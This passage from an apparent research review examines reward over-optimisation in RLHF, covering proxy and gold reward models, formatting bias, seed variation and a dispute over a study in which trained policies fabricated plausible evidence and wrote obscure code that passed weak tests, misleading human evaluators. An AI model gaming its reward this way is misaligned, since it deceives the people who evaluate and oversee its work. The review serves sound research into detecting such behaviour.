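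Total drift does not explain the difference either. The policies trained by Wang and colleagues moved 112 to 261 nats from their starting models, further than the point at which gold reward peaked for Ono and colleagues. But these totals cover whole responses, which differ greatly in length. Summaries of Reddit posts usually run to about 50 tokens, so 100 nats would be about 2 nats per token. Wang and colleagues' policies drifted less than 1 nat per token in every combination, so they may have changed less in style at each point in the text despite the higher totals.

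The runs may also have ended too soon to show a large decline. In the equation that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, the gold reward at r times the peak distance is r(1 − log r) times its peak value. Doubling the KL divergence after the peak multiplies the distance by 1.41 and reduces the gain by only 8%, while quadrupling the divergence would reduce it by 39%. For the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy, an 8% reduction would be about 0.09, which is within the observed range. In one run of that combination, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600, so a longer run might have shown a clear decline.

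Run length alone does not explain every case. Ono and colleagues trained a Qwen policy of similar size for 500 steps on AlpacaFarm, and it finished below its starting model. Proxy quality is probably another factor. Those AlpacaFarm proxies were trained on responses from one model, whereas each of Wang and colleagues' proxies was trained on responses from three model families and may have handled unfamiliar text better. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* gives this idea some support. In its experiments, gold reward kept rising only near the starting model under a KL penalty, but it kept rising at greater divergences under a method that discouraged text unlike the proxy's training data. Nobody has varied the penalty, the run length and the variety of the proxy's training data in one experiment.

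### Are the gold models a fair substitute for people?

All these conclusions depend on the gold models. Wang and colleagues used two, which chose the same response in 91.4% of pairs, and checked the average of their scores against language models from other families. Two versions of Gemma 4 agreed with this gold score on 85.4% and 86.4% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it could decide. In 23.8% of cases, it changed its choice when the two responses were swapped. If each of those cases counts as half an agreement, its agreement rate falls to about 79%.

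The Gemma judges agreed with the gold score almost as often as they agreed with each other, which was on 88% to 89% of pairs. The gold score is therefore not an unusual measure of quality by the standards of current language models. It also did not simply favour longer responses, since the shorter response won 55.6% of the preference pairs.

Agreement with people is lower. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the Qwen-based gold model chose the preferred response 70.6% of the time and the Llama-based one 77.3%. The gold models belong to a series that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on 26 million preference pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. People checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human labels checked much of the rest.

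Human annotators agree with one another at similar rates, so those figures are not necessarily poor. But they suggest that the two gold models disagree with human judgement on many of the same pairs. If the 91.4% agreement held on the human benchmark, both models would contradict the human label on about 22% of pairs, compared with only 7% if their errors were independent. Some of these shared disagreements would be due to noise in the human labels, but averaging the two models removes none of them.

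A bias towards formatting that the proxy and gold models share would matter most here. Zhang and colleagues found that leading reward models favour lists and bold text, as people and GPT-4 do. Liu and colleagues report that the Qwen-based gold model's accuracy is 91.9% when the better response has the more attractive style and 70.1% when the worse response does. For the Llama-based gold model, the figures are 97.0% and 86.5%. If the gold models also overrate formatting, removing it lowers both the proxy and gold scores, and the calculation counts only the difference, so the 35% attributed to formatting could be too low.

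The results on invented facts and unanswered questions do not depend on the gold score, because the team knew which items were fictitious and had the correct answers to the factual questions. A judge model labelled the responses, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case. The exact unbacked shares are less certain, because a different standard of quality would change them all. Human ratings of the trained policies' answers would be the most useful addition, especially for long and heavily formatted ones.

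### Formatting in public models

Wang and colleagues examined three public model series, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, to see whether the same habits appear in larger models. For each series, the developers had released the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of training. The team had every version respond once to each of 1,000 prompts, then counted the features with the same detection programs.

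The share of responses with structured formatting rose at the DPO stage in all three series, by 24 percentage points for Tulu 3, 23 for OLMo 2 and 15 for OLMo 3. It then stayed level through the final stage, where the reward came from checkable answers instead of a learned reward model. Many OLMo 3 responses reached the 1,024-token limit, but raising it to 3,400 changed the increases by less than one point.

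The timing suggests that preference training caused the extra formatting. DPO has no separate proxy, so the preference data could be the cause. This is consistent with the experiments in which a few hundred planted pairs were enough to create a format bias. Tulu 3 is built on Llama, so the increase is not limited to Qwen models or to proxies made from them. The comparison cannot show how much of the added formatting is excessive, because readers may find some of it useful.

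## How far chance, code and setup can change a result

Most of the experiments so far used a gold model in place of people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired human evaluators instead. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training made policies more convincing without making them more correct. Another team later checked the code and found that the question-answering policy had seldom received enough text to work out the answer. That team repeated the training in only one setting, where the result reversed.

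### Policies that became more convincing

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The reward came from either a task-specific proxy, trained on people's judgements of such arguments, or a general proxy, trained on votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

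For programming, a code model of the same size solved problems from APPS, which has about 34 tests per problem. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The team chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

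Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated answers, with the passage and three minutes for each, and 10 students evaluated programs, with ten minutes for each. For 250 questions per setting, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific proxy | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
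| Questions, general proxy | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any setting. The trained question-answering policy invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed simple tests. One wrong program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

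As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with a reward for correctness. Correctness rose, and the evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training with the flawed rewards. The training code could therefore improve correctness when the reward measured it. The control did not establish that the policies were given enough of each story to answer well.

### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

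In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they had meant to build on this work. They reran the question-answering experiment with the general proxy, and again the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each favoured one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

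The code turned out to cut the stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. A policy that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time. The starting model was already right about 52% of the time, so honest answering could have raised its accuracy by only about five percentage points.

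The proxies were given even less information. During PPO, both received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific proxy had also been trained without the story. Neither could check an argument against the story, so a fabricated quotation could score as well as a real one.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the proxy the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer inputs, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. They also ran the new model and prompts with the same text missing as before.

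| Setup | Story given to the policy | Story given to the proxy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First part | None | About 52%, then about 50% |
| New model and prompts | First part | None | Stayed near chance, without the decline |
| All three changes | Whole | Whole | 49%, then 72% |

The last two rows show that access to the story made a large difference. The cause of the original decline is less clear. Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing text, but the decline was gone in the middle row, even though the text was still missing. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have mattered too, unless the difference was due to chance. Testing Llama 2 with complete stories would help identify the cause, but an average story is longer than the model's 4,096-token limit.

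Whether a run counts as reward hacking also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues count a run only if correctness falls while the proxy reward rises. Wen and colleagues also count a large rise in reward without a matching rise in correctness. The middle run would still meet this looser definition if its reward rose enough.

### What the correction leaves open

The re-examination did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain a policy with the task-specific proxy, although the same text was missing in that setting. Each corrected run took about three days on eight A100 processors, and the team could run only one at a time. They do not report how much the corrected result varies between seeds, but a 23-point gain would be large for seed variation alone.

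The evidence for the programming result is stronger. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain this policy, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward was also tied to correctness, since a program had to pass two tests to earn it.

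Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the post, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They say they deliberately designed the reward with these flaws, withholding the passage from the proxy to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They point out that common training software also truncates inputs. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended because they neither prompted the policy to deceive nor rewarded deception directly.

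Weak supervision is reasonable to study, but a judge who isn't given the story is a poor imitation of a hurried reader. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read the passage. In the earlier debate experiments that the reply cites, judges who could not read the whole text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Cutting the policy's copy of the story does not imitate weak supervision, because it limits the policy instead of the judge.

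The original paper also presented the setup as standard practice. An appendix table lists the task-specific proxy's inputs without a passage, so Chandna and colleagues are not quite right, in the proxy's case, that the paper never mentioned the missing information. But a reader could easily miss this detail, and the table omits the cut to 482 tokens.

Chandna and colleagues object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often optimising for human approval rewards misleading answers in ordinary RLHF, though they do not dispute that it can.

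Wen and colleagues tested whether their result could have arisen because they happened to hire evaluators who were unusually easy to mislead. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, and tests across evaluators gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. But every evaluator in a setting judged the same trained policy, so these tests don't measure how much the result would vary with the training seed.

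### Confidence intervals from three seeds

Ono and colleagues, whose runs on two datasets appeared earlier, published means and standard deviations over three seeds. These are enough to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average result of their recipe:

mean ± t · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation across runs and n is the number of runs. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. With many runs t is close to 2, but with three it is 4.30, so the interval extends 2.48 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

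| Dataset and policy | Starting model | After Dr. GRPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 7.6% to 34.4% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | 59.2% to 74.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 47.5% to 79.7% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 84.2% to 95.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 14.2% to 39.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 32.4% to 52.2% |

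The three large gains on TL;DR are clear, because their intervals lie far above the starting win rates. Pythia 1B's gain is small, and its interval includes the starting model's 15.7%, so three runs are too few to tell whether training improved the policy or made it worse. The runs do support the claim that Pythia 1B over-optimised, since its win rate had peaked at 55.8%, well above the whole interval.

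Both AlpacaFarm intervals also include the starting win rate, so neither decline is certain by this standard, but this does not show that there was no effect. If the 1.5-billion-parameter recipe had no average effect, three runs would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The larger policy's win rate also fell, which makes a real decline on AlpacaFarm more likely than either result does alone.

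Each seed had its own starting model, so the best test would compare each policy with the model it started from. Ono and colleagues do not publish those individual differences, but the starting win rates varied by less than a point, so this comparison would change the result little. In the case most favourable to the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm, the interval for its 10.9-point fall would end almost exactly at zero.

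The table assumes that the published standard deviations divide by n − 1, as is usual for estimates from a sample. Some software divides by n by default, and if the published figures were calculated that way, the intervals would be 22% wider.

When two methods are compared, the results of both can vary between runs. Welch's test allows the two methods' standard deviations to differ. By this test, Ono and colleagues' SignCert-PO clearly beat Dr. GRPO with Pythia 1B on TL;DR (60.0% against 21.0%) and Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm (48.6% against 26.9%). The 8.5-point lead with Qwen 3B on AlpacaFarm is borderline. Variation between runs could explain the other three differences, including an 8.4-point lead with Pythia 2.8B.

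### How many runs are enough

The first few extra runs narrow the confidence interval most. It extends 2.48 standard deviations either side of the mean with three runs, 1.24 with five and 0.72 with ten. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark without language models, reports a similar improvement in practice. Averaged over its tasks, the half-width of the interval fell from about 40% of the mean score with three seeds to 22% with five.

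Small gains need many more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates the number of runs per method needed to establish a gain when runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. These numbers match a standard formula:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/g²,

where g is the true gain. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. Comparing a policy with a starting model that barely varies takes only half as many, so about ten runs would probably settle whether Pythia 1B gains 5 points.

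The standard deviation in this formula has to be the one between independent training runs. Evaluating a single policy on ten times as many prompts estimates that policy's win rate more precisely, but doesn't show how another seed would have turned out.

These calculations also assume that results are roughly normally distributed, which is not the case when training occasionally collapses. In Huang and colleagues' repetitions of the summarisation pipeline, two of the four smallest policies ended with win rates below 20%. If one run in five collapses, a set of three runs will include no collapses about half the time, and their standard deviation will be small despite the risk.

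Coste and colleagues used a single policy seed for most of their PPO figures because three seeds had shown little variation. But three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. If results are normally distributed and three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 points.

The larger spreads in Ono and colleagues' results need not conflict with what Coste and colleagues observed. Coste and colleagues changed only the policy-training seed, whereas Ono and colleagues repeated every stage after pretraining.

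### Seeds within seeds

The difference between these designs matters because the sources of variation are nested. All policies trained against one reward model share whatever is unusual about it.

In an invented example, win rates vary with a standard deviation of 4 points between reward models and 3 points between policy seeds on the same reward model. With m reward models and k policy seeds on each, the standard error of the average win rate is

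√(4²/m + 3²/(mk)).

Adding policy seeds reduces only the second term. Adding reward models reduces both.

| Reward models | Policy seeds on each | Policy runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1.9 points |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 1.0 point |

Five policies, each trained on a different reward model, give a more precise average than 25 policies trained on the same one. Training the extra reward models takes more compute, but a small proxy usually needs little compared with a reinforcement learning run.

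Using a single reward model also makes the result look more certain than it is. The five policies trained against it would typically differ by about 3 points, so a researcher who treated them as independent would report a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points. The true standard error is three times as large, but the researcher could not tell this from the five results.

Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs have this limitation, because they used only one reward model per family.

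In Coste and colleagues' one-seed figures, the single-proxy baseline is an average over five proxies, but each ensemble result comes from one policy trained on one set of five. The baseline and ensemble results therefore have different amounts of uncertainty, although combining the five proxies should itself reduce some of the variation between reward models.

Sharing a reward model can help when comparing two methods. If a weak proxy lowers both win rates by 4 points, the difference between them stays the same. But the difference changes if the proxy affects one method more than the other, and the proxies in Coste and colleagues' experiment did differ in how easily a policy could exploit them. Training both methods on each of several proxies would keep the comparison paired and show whether one method's advantage holds beyond a single proxy.

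### Variation from pretraining

Even runs that each use a new starting model, new pairs and a new proxy usually begin from the same downloaded pretrained network, so Ono and colleagues' intervals leave out variation from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues had measured the effect of this variation on T5 reward models by repeating the pretraining, and two later studies repeated pretraining for networks closer to those in the other experiments.

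van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new versions of each of the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this gives ten seeds per size. The seed changed the initial weights and the way the training text was shuffled and divided into batches, while the text itself and all other settings stayed the same.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds. Only two runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their training loss had jumped abruptly during pretraining.

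Individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, and found values of about 0.5 between seeds. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 63% of the time. Reward models with different pretraining seeds also had similar average accuracy but differed in their individual choices.

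Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found much larger effects after fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

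All 278 networks had final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, and most learned the fine-tuning task well, with a median accuracy of 89% on unmixed groups. On mixed groups, their accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss poorly predicted which networks would do best on mixed groups. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the top 15, about as many as a random choice would give.

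Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each to compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The fine-tuning seed had much less effect, except for networks of borderline quality. A researcher who repeated only the fine-tuning would therefore have missed most of the variation.

They also tested language models, using the ten PolyPythias seeds at each of two sizes. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked them questions that required combining two of the facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

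An intervention suggests that these differences lie in what the networks represent internally. When Yang and Park trained the worst 160-million-parameter model to match a strong one's activations in a late layer, its accuracy rose from 22% to 40%. When they instead trained it to match its own original activations, its accuracy rose only to 26%.

Neither study trained policies against a reward model, so neither measured how much the pretraining seed changes over-optimisation. The results on mixed groups are still relevant, because a proxy also has to score text unlike its training examples once the policy drifts. PolyPythias includes models of the sizes that Coste and colleagues used for their two smaller proxies, and that *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used for its policy and proxies. A team could therefore repeat either kind of experiment with ten pretraining seeds per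 proxy size without doing any pretraining.
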